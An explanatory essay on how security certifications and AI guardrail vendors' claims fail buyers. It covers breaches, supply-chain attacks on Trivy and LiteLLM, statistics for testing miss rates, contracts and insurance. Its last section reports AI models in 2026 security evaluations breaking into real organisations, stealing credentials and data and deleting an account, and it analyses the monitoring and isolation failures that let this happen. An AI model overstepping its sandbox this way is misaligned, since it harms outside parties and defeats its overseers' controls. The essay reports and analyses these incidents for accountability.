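Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American shops and restaurants. In late December 2007, attackers used SQL injection, entering database commands into a web form on its corporate network. They spent months working their way towards the payment network. In April 2008, while the attackers were inside the corporate network, the security firm Trustwave assessed Heartland as compliant with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. The attackers then installed sniffers, programs that copy data as it crosses a network, and took about 130 million card numbers. The numbers crossed Heartland's internal network unencrypted. PCI DSS allowed this because it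 required encryption in transit only on open, public networks.

Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said afterwards that the assessments had been worthless. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. This may well have been true, because investigators who examine a breached network nearly always find a broken rule. But a certificate is not much help to a bank that relied on it if a breach is enough to show that it no longer counted. After a similar breach in 2005, a bank sued the assessor in *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*.

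The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive. That November, attackers got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They infected the tills with malware that read card data while it was briefly unencrypted in memory, and took about 40 million card numbers. Staff of a US Senate committee concluded in 2014 that Target had not responded to several automated warnings from its own security software.

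Consultants from Verizon tested the network just after the breach. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, they reached the tills of one store from a deli scale in another, and cracked 86% of the passwords they obtained. PCI DSS does not require a company to separate its card systems from the rest of its network, but if they are not separated, the whole network is in scope for the assessment. So an assessor who accepts a network diagram without trying to break through the separation it shows may be examining the wrong set of machines.

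It is unknown whether Trustwave did this at Target. In a 2014 lawsuit, two banks alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network in September 2013 without finding vulnerabilities, and that it monitored the network around the clock. Trustwave denied monitoring the network, and the banks dropped the lawsuit within weeks.

### DigiNotar: a locked room and an open network

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The accounting firm PwC had audited it against a European standard for such companies. An attacker broke into its web servers in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates in July, at least 531 in all. Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

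The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar. The company kept the machines that issued certificates in a room shielded against electromagnetic eavesdropping, but an intruder could reach them over its management network. The machines all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator login, with a weak password, gave access to all of them. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. An auditor who visits can see the shielded room, but has to attack the network, or hire someone to attack it, to find the other weaknesses.

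DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not disclose the breach. An outside security audit then wrongly concluded that all of them had been revoked. The false Google certificate was still valid. The public learned of the breach in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

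### Delve: were there real audits at all?

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve of supplying SOC 2 reports with no genuine audit behind them. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that prepares companies for audits. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, that audit firms signed without checking, and that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

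DeepDelver, who worked for a Delve customer, also describes warning signs that any buyer could have noticed. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid for skilled security testers at only $30 an hour. Before the customer had done any work, Delve offered it a public "trust page" listing security measures the customer didn't have. DeepDelver admits that the customer also adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If that is typical, some of Delve's customers were partly at fault.

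Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The newsletter 1 Smart Business Story reported that Delve attributed the similarity of the reports to standard industry templates. There is also a dispute over whether the AI company Lovable is a customer. DeepDelver names it as one and the newsletter describes it as moving to a rival, but Lovable said that it is not a Delve customer.

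Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company, and a class action followed, according to WeMoral. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also reports Delve's exit from Y Combinator. Neither event is a finding by a court, a regulator or the accounting profession, so the allegations remain unproven.

The template defence is a reasonable answer to part of the accusation, because SOC 2 reports are repetitive and a shared template would explain a shared typo. But it doesn't account for how an auditor's conclusions could exist before the auditor had seen any evidence. A buyer worried about a particular report can ask the auditor, not the vendor, which records it sampled and when.

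IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may themselves be exposed to liability. In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared the whole market to the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in that market, so it has an interest in buyers becoming choosier.

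### Trivy and LiteLLM: when the scanner is the way in

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use as a gateway to many AI models. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM got its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. (ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security.) Within a week of the accusations against Delve, attackers had published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The attack seems to have come through a security tool that an honest auditor might well have approved, so the alleged problems with Delve's certifications may not explain it.

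That tool was Trivy, a free scanner that looks for known flaws in software. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration to steal an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other companies' build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish software. Companies that requested one of those versions, even one they had used for years, received the attackers' code.

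The first half of the 204-line malicious script stole passwords and keys, and the second half was the real scanner, so users saw a normal scan. GitHub, which hosts the code, displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered versions. Aqua removed the malicious files within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published infected copies on Docker Hub, another distribution site. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had downloaded the affected copies between 19 and 23 March that their credentials might have been stolen. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds separately, were affected.

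LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses: the pipeline had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the passwords for publishing new releases. They present this as their "understanding". Aqua has confirmed the compromise of Trivy in detail, but the account of how it spread to LiteLLM is LiteLLM's own best explanation.

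The effect on users is harder to establish. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that the two versions, published on 24 March, contained credential-stealing code and were available for about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, but according to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*, CloudSEK does not treat this as proof that any particular organisation was breached.

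Oversight tools were among the software at risk. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists Guardrails and Opik, Comet's own evaluation tool, among the packages that depend on LiteLLM. LangWatch, which also sells evaluation software, runs its evaluators through LiteLLM, but said its customers were safe because it pins its dependencies, fixing the exact version of each outside component. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependencies were also pinned.

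A genuine SOC 2 audit probably would not have prevented this. Auditors like to see a vulnerability scanner in a pipeline, and one could have correctly confirmed that LiteLLM scanned its releases, but the attackers got in through that scan.

LiteLLM then tightened its pipeline and began signing its Docker images cryptographically, so that users could check where the images came from. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October, and this time LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM spotted the mistake at the time and removed the file but never cancelled the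 key. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed the file, and here the attackers controlled the signing process.

The bank should therefore ask its guardrail vendor some questions that the vendor's certificate doesn't cover. Which outside components does the tool contain? Does the vendor pin each one to an exact copy of the code, rather than to a label that someone can move? Can the security scanner read the passwords for publishing releases? After the last leak, who checked that every old key had stopped working? If the vendor can't answer these questions in writing, it probably hasn't investigated them.

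### Testing an accuracy claim

Suppose a vendor tells a bank that its guardrail misses fewer than 1% of harmful messages. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that couldn't support claims like this, but the bank can check the claim before anything goes wrong. It collects *n* harmful messages and runs them through the guardrail, which catches every one.

This doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

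(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean cases the bound is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximation. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing that test without a miss. With 60 clean cases the bank can only say "under 5%".

If the guardrail misses something, the claim may still be true, but the bank needs more cases to support it.

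| Misses found | Cases needed for "under 5%" | Cases needed for "under 1%" | Cases needed for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,800 |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans on 299 cases but extends the test to 473 whenever it gets one miss, and accepts the guardrail if there are no more, a guardrail with a 1% miss rate passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A vendor can distort the result much more by running many tests and publishing only the best. A guardrail that misses 1% of cases has about an even chance of a perfect score on at least one of 14 separate batches of 300.

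Only harmful cases count towards *n*. A vendor that reports no misses in 10,000 test messages may have drawn them from ordinary traffic, in which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With only ten harmful cases, the bank can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 26%. Thirty attacks, each reworded ten times, could provide little more evidence than thirty cases. The bank also has to test harmless messages at the same settings, because a guardrail that blocks everything would also have no misses. The same arithmetic applies to audits. If an auditor samples 25 closed accounts and finds no exceptions, the control could still be failing 11% of the time.

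#### Do the test cases resemble real traffic?

The bound applies only to the kind of message that the bank sampled. Suppose that all 300 test cases are blunt requests in English, but a fifth of the harmful messages at the bank are in other languages or disguised as fiction, and the guardrail misses 40% of those. Its real miss rate is then at least 8%, even though it caught every test case. Attackers also notice which messages get through and send more of them, so a representative sample may no longer be representative a few months later.

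To test the guardrail on realistic cases, the bank needs harmful messages that it found without the guardrail's help. These can come from fraud complaints, attacks written by its own staff, or a random sample of traffic, though reading such a sample is slow and turns up only one miss in nearly 20,000 messages. The guardrail's own log of blocked messages is the worst source, because the guardrail has already caught all of them and will score nearly 100% however many others it misses. The bank should keep its test messages from the vendor, because once the vendor has trained the guardrail on them, they no longer test how it handles new ones.

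#### After an update

When the vendor replaces the model, the 300 clean results come from a version that the bank no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still miss things that the old one caught. The bank can rerun its private cases along with some recent ones, and should do the same when it changes the guardrail's sensitivity.

One miss on the rerun doesn't necessarily mean the guardrail has declined. A guardrail with a miss rate of only 0.1% will miss at least one of 300 cases about a quarter of the time. Knowing when to test is harder. If a vendor won't let the bank stay on a fixed version and won't tell it about changes in advance, the bank has to test on a schedule, and any result may be out of date by the following week.

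## Allocating losses by contract and insurance

A bank that can't keep testing its guardrail can ask the vendor to guarantee in writing that the guardrail works and to agree to pay if it doesn't. Vendors' standard terms rarely include either commitment. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement for high-risk systems, but that agreement covers information and technical access and leaves the parties to decide who bears a loss.

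### What the standard terms promise

The guardrails-ai library is released under the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence. Users get the software "as is", with no warranty, and are solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The contributors owe no damages unless they agreed to in writing or the law requires it, for instance because they were grossly negligent. A company that builds a paid product on the library may give its own customers a warranty, but it must then indemnify the contributors against any resulting claims. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is released under the shorter MIT licence, which also excludes warranties and liability. These terms seem fair enough, since both tools are free and anyone can read their code.

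Paying customers get a little more protection. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, as it stood in 2025, the company warrants that an online service will meet its service-level agreement, which mainly covers uptime. If the service falls short, customers get a credit on their bill. Since Microsoft's content filter lets requests through when it fails, a day without any filtering might not count as downtime. For subscriptions, the agreement caps Microsoft's liability at what the customer paid for the product in the twelve months before the incident, and it excludes lost revenue and indirect losses. Microsoft also defends customers against copyright claims over what its AI models generate, but only if they have kept certain safeguards on. Customers who want to audit the service mostly get reports from auditors that Microsoft hired.

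CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. In a 2026 securities filing, CrowdStrike says it usually warrants that its service will meet general industry standards and work materially as its online help pages describe. Under its published terms as of 2025, it does not guarantee that it will find every threat, customers agree not to hold it responsible for those it misses, and its liability is limited to the fees for the product. Its usual indemnity covers only claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property. CrowdStrike also sells AI oversight tools. In 2025 it bought Pangea, which detects attacks on AI systems. In November 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it was buying two more AI oversight firms: Fiddler, which monitors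 AI models, and Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them.

A warranty that a tool will work as documented covers only the performance the vendor describes in the documentation. If the help pages include a warning that quality "might vary" in some languages, a guardrail that misses half the harmful messages in Hungarian arguably works as documented.

Many AI vendors give no warranty that their product will match its documentation. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compared AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online. Only 17% of the AI contracts included this warranty, against 42% of the SaaS contracts. Liability caps differed much less, appearing in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the SaaS contracts.

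People widely repeat these figures, sometimes incorrectly. They come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Mack describes the AI contracts only as a "sampling" from various vendors, without saying how many there were or how TermScout chose them, and does not single out oversight tools. A second figure of 17% is the share of AI vendors that commit to complying with all applicable laws (36% for SaaS), which is not a promise that the customer will comply. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* says 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's subscription fee and credits the figure to a law firm, but Mack gives no such amount. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* says most SaaS contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees.

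Contract terms may be improving for buyers in some respects. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract software, lists audit rights and incident notification among the clauses becoming standard, but accuracy warranties among those still disputed. Banks in the EU have some extra leverage because, since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. It is doubtful whether a chat assistant counts as one of those functions.

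### What the bank recovers

Suppose the guardrail misses a fraudster's messages and the bank loses €4 million: €2.5 million repaid to customers, €500,000 spent on investigation and repairs, and €1 million in lost business. The bank pays the vendor €120,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The bank can recover at most the cap or its recoverable loss, whichever is smaller. Here that is €120,000, or 3% of the loss.

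Other terms would change the result as follows.

| Contract term | Most the bank can recover | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of twelve months' fees | €120,000 | 3% |
| Cap of three times annual fees | €360,000 | 9% |
| Cap of ten times annual fees | €1.2 million | 30% |
| Twelve-month cap, plus an uncapped indemnity for customers' claims | €2.62 million | 65.5% |
| No cap for gross negligence, but lost business excluded | €3 million | 75% |
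| No cap or exclusions for gross negligence | €4 million | 100% |

All of these are upper limits. To recover anything, the bank still has to show that the vendor broke the contract or a legal duty. That is hard if the contract has no accuracy warranty and the guardrail would miss about 50 messages even in a normal month, so the bank may recover nothing.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the bank. The usual indemnity for intellectual property would pay nothing here, because the customers' claims are not about intellectual property. A broader one still needs careful drafting. If it falls under the general cap, the bank's recovery is again limited to 3%. If the bank repays its customers before they make a claim, as it may well do, the vendor may argue that there was no claim to indemnify.

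To use the exception for gross negligence, the bank has to prove something close to recklessness. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, and would otherwise collect the €120,000, the exception is worth 10% of the remaining €3.88 million, or €388,000 on average. A lawsuit could easily use that up, since proving such claims can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not millions, according to lawyers interviewed for TechTarget's *What the Delta-CrowdStrike lawsuit may mean for IT contracts*. The exception may still help in settlement talks, because the vendor can't be sure of winning either. Some countries' laws also override contractual caps in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

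### CrowdStrike and Delta

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent Falcon a set of new rules for recognising attacks. One rule used 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that applied it received only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory outside the permitted range. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine instead of just the program, and the machine often crashed again when it restarted. CrowdStrike's validation software should have rejected the file but had a bug. The company also sent the rules to customers everywhere at once instead of trying them on a few machines first. By the time it withdrew them 78 minutes later, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

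Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, according to Gizmodo. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes a 2022 contract between the two companies that limited both sides' liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's maximum liability below $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That would be less than 2% of Delta's $500 million net loss, so a large airline got slightly worse terms, relative to its loss, than the imaginary bank.

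Delta replied that the contract doesn't cap liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In a letter to Delta's lawyer, CrowdStrike (2024) repeated its apology but denied both. It also blamed Delta's outdated computer systems for the slow recovery and said that Delta had turned down offers of help. American and United recovered much faster, which gives this argument some weight, but it concerns only how long the disruption lasted, since Delta's computers would have crashed anyway.

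Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on Georgia's economic loss rule. Under that rule, a party to a contract generally can't sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for purely financial losses unless the other side broke a separate duty. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

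The judge allowed Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike to proceed. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong".

The computer trespass claim also survived. Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. CrowdStrike says the contract gave it permission.

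Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices. Reports differ on the fraud claim. CRN says the judge dismissed it, while ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* says everything except the withdrawn claims goes ahead. The passages of the ruling that CRN quotes suggest that she narrowed the claim by removing statements CrowdStrike made before the companies signed their contract.

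Delta could still lose. A Georgia court can dismiss a complaint only if it is certain that no claim could succeed, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract's limits did not persuade the judge. When CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, almost two years after the outage, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery. No court had yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the cap applies.

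Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse. A federal judge dismissed their class action because federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in a one-word ruling. The US government has closed its investigation of Delta over the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

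A bank with an exception for gross negligence in its guardrail contract shouldn't rely too heavily on Delta's progress. The exception would probably help after a botched update, because a judge can see sending an untested file to millions of machines at once as possibly reckless. Missing 50 harmful messages out of 1,000 is not that kind of act, particularly if the vendor told the bank to expect it, so the exception would probably do little for an ordinary missed detection.

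### The case for caps

Vendors have a good argument for limiting their liability. Suppose 100 banks each pay a vendor €120,000 a year, for a total of €12 million. If one bad update costs every bank €4 million, the losses come to €400 million, or more than 33 years of the vendor's revenue. The vendor can't pay that, so a promise to pay it would be worth little. Vendors also can't control how customers use the tool or which settings they choose. For the same fee, one customer may use the guardrail to screen questions about opening hours and another to screen transfers of millions of euros.

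Mack reports that vendors also object to accuracy warranties in particular, arguing that a rigid warranty would be hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic.

A cap on the vendor's liability leaves the bank to bear the rest of the loss, though the bank knows less about how the guardrail works. The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent failures. Suppose that testing the guardrail on the bank's own traffic would cost €50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €4 million loss from 3% to 1%. The testing would save €80,000 a year on average, more than it costs. But with liability capped at €120,000, the vendor would save only 2% of €120,000, or €2,400, so it won't pay for the testing. The bank could pay for it if it knew that the risk was 3%.

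Vendors can reply that a bad failure drives customers away, which costs them far more than any liability cap. CrowdStrike's experience gives this limited support. The outage and related matters had cost the company about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* and a later quarterly report. That is a good deal more than it says it owes Delta. Yet CRN reported in 2025 that the effect on CrowdStrike's business appeared minimal, and CrowdStrike's chief executive was already talking about a "comeback story". CrowdStrike is a market leader whose customers would find it hard to switch, so a small guardrail vendor might suffer much more.

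The point about settings is a good reason to cap liability when the customer's settings caused the failure, but not when the vendor alone was at fault, and Delta had not configured the faulty Falcon update. A fairer contract would set a low cap for ordinary misses and a much higher one for failures that only the vendor could have prevented, such as an untested update, a malicious release or a filter that silently stops working.

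A vendor can give a warranty even if its tool behaves randomly. It can't promise to catch every message, but it can promise to miss fewer than 5% of an agreed kind, and the two sides can agree on a test in advance. The guardrail might pass, for example, if it missed no more than three of 153 fresh cases. Mack suggests tying warranties to performance measures like this, with retraining or service credits as the remedy. Credits would do little for a bank that has lost €4 million, but a failed test could also give the bank the right to end the contract, or could remove the cap until the vendor fixes the problem.

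### What insurance adds

The vendor may not have €4 million, even if it signs a contract agreeing to pay it. Professional liability insurance, which technology companies often call errors and omissions cover, pays a vendor's legal costs and damages when customers claim that its careless work cost them money. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered settlements to some customers, in amounts it calls immaterial, and it expects its insurers to cover them entirely.

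A guardrail vendor's insurance gives less protection than its certificate suggests. The limit usually applies to the total of all claims in a year. If the vendor has €2 million of cover and a bad update costs ten banks €4 million each, each bank gets €200,000, or 5% of its loss. Legal costs often reduce this further because they come out of the same €2 million. The policy normally pays only if it is in force when the customer claims, so a vendor that has stopped paying premiums by then has no cover. These policies also tend to exclude liability that the vendor has accepted by contract beyond what the law would impose, so an uncapped indemnity may not be fully insured. A bank should ask to see the policy's exclusions before it makes concessions to get one.

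Insurers have started to exclude AI as well. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they matter less to the bank's claim.

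The Berkley wording would leave a guardrail vendor with very little coverage, because practically everything the vendor sells is AI. The vendor would still have a policy and could still show customers a certificate. The effect of an exclusion limited to generative AI is less clear. The guardrail only classifies text, but an insurer could argue that the loss arose from the assistant it failed to restrain, which does generate text.

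Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018, so a vendor can promise a customer a certain error rate and the insurer covers the cost if the tool falls short. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. The same year, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. In cybersecurity, CrowdStrike similarly gives customers of its managed security service a limited warranty that covers some of their costs after a breach, and it has insured itself against having to pay.

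An insurer that tests a tool before covering it has a better reason to be honest than an auditor paid by the vendor, because the insurer loses money if the tool is bad. But this applies only to losses the policy covers. If the policy covers up to €1 million and excludes fraud, the insurer has no particular reason to find out how the guardrail handles fraudsters. Like the bank, it also has few realistic harmful cases to test with, and new products have few past claims to base a price on.

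The bank can also buy its own insurance, which may pay out sooner than a lawsuit against the vendor, but insurers dispute claims too. United Airlines' cyber insurer says it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. After Southwest Airlines had a computer failure in 2016, one of its insurers refused to pay a $10 million layer of cover. A court sided with the airline in January 2026, almost ten years after the failure, as Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* describes.

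The bank also has to describe its safeguards accurately when it applies for insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had claimed to use multi-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone) on systems that didn't have it. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. If a bank tells its insurer that a guardrail screens every message after someone has switched off part of the scanning, it could be unable to recover its losses from either the vendor or the insurer.

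## Reconstructing a failure: the 2026 test-environment breaches

To recover money under a contract or an insurance policy, a claimant must first show what failed and who controlled it. The breaches during Irregular's tests are a useful example because several of the companies involved have published accounts that don't quite agree. Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for security risks before their release. Investors valued it at a reported $450 million in 2025, according to Robinson (2026), who writes about electronic evidence. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

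The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. To measure what a model can do, its developer switches off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using it for hacking. That leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

### From January to September

The earliest known breach happened in January, during a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Others followed from April, and Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Nobody seems to have noticed at the time.

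OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its test environments prompted Anthropic to start searching its own old test records for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had found three incidents by the second. It informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

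Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case the same week. Google learned of its three breaches at the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed them on 18 September.

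Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told the developers in late July. That fits OpenAI's account, but Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says the company acted after working on the problem with a customer. So Irregular does not seem to have discovered the fault in its own tests.

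The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this count was incomplete. The AI agent that Anthropic used for the search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the January breach only in August, while collecting material for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and on 9 September Anthropic reported finding nothing else of similar severity. To judge a figure like "three incidents in 141,006 runs", a reader needs to know how the company chose the runs and how it searched them.

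| Developer | Model | What happened to the outside organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | The model took control of a machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs got into the same company's systems; one downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | The model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's live database |
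| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | The model broke into one company's systems, then recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| OpenAI | Not named | The model broke into a website, then found and used credentials for it |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | The model exploited a weakness at a company that Meta has not named |
| Google | Gemini | The model got into three companies' systems; Google says it caused no damage |

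The table adds up to nine breached organisations, but some may be counted more than once. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same website, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts in its victim's system that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there. There could also be undisclosed victims. In August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

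The damage is hard to assess too, since nearly all the public information comes from the developers and Irregular. When Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 breach in July, it covered the stolen credentials and the access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deleted account. Robinson notes a press report, which Meta has not confirmed, that Meta's model altered the company's internal environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

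### Who held each control

One way to divide responsibility is to list every control that could have prevented or reduced the harm, and ask of each one who could change it, who could check it, and who had agreed to check it. Only the contracts would show who had agreed to check each control, and they are not public. The companies' own accounts partly answer the other two questions.

| Control | What went wrong | Anthropic's account | Irregular's account |
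|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Test machines could reach the internet | A "misunderstanding" between the companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about | Internet access was "unintentionally made available" |
| Fictional names | A fictional company shared its name with a real website | Irregular chose the name | Its engineers chose the name, and their check missed the website |
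| Prompt wording | The prompt denied internet access and put nothing off limits | It was Anthropic's prompt | The instructions gave the target's internal addresses and did not send models elsewhere |
| Live monitoring | Nobody stopped the runs | Real-time monitoring would have helped | Existing tools also flag the attacks that a test calls for |
| Log review | Nobody found the breaches for months | Both companies could have been more thorough | The breaches were rare and usually came late in long runs |
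| Notification | The breached organisations heard weeks or months later | Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, though it could not reach one at first | Irregular ensured that the affected parties knew |

Anthropic calls the network failure both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding, and who is at fault depends on which it was. A misconfiguration means someone set up the machines differently from how they intended, while a misunderstanding means the two companies intended different things. If Irregular promised a sealed network and left it open, the fault is mainly Irregular's. If Irregular meant to allow some internet access and Anthropic wrote a prompt stating that there was none, they share the fault. OpenAI says the tests were intended to be isolated, which suggests a misconfiguration. But Irregular describes controlled internet access as "at times critical" for realistic tests and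 promises to agree each test's set-up with customers more clearly in future, which suggests a misunderstanding. A written specification of the test, if one exists, would probably settle this.

Irregular is most open about the fictional company's name. It normally checks that a fictional company doesn't share a name with a real one, but the check missed this one because the real company's website was obscure. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because someone can register a matching name at any time. But the shared name explains only some of the breaches, and it would have done no harm on a sealed network.

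The prompt was Anthropic's responsibility, at least in its own tests. Irregular is right that the instructions didn't send the models to outside systems, but Anthropic is also right that they didn't rule those systems out. The false statement about internet access made this worse because it gave the models a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The new wording is still correct if someone leaves the network open.

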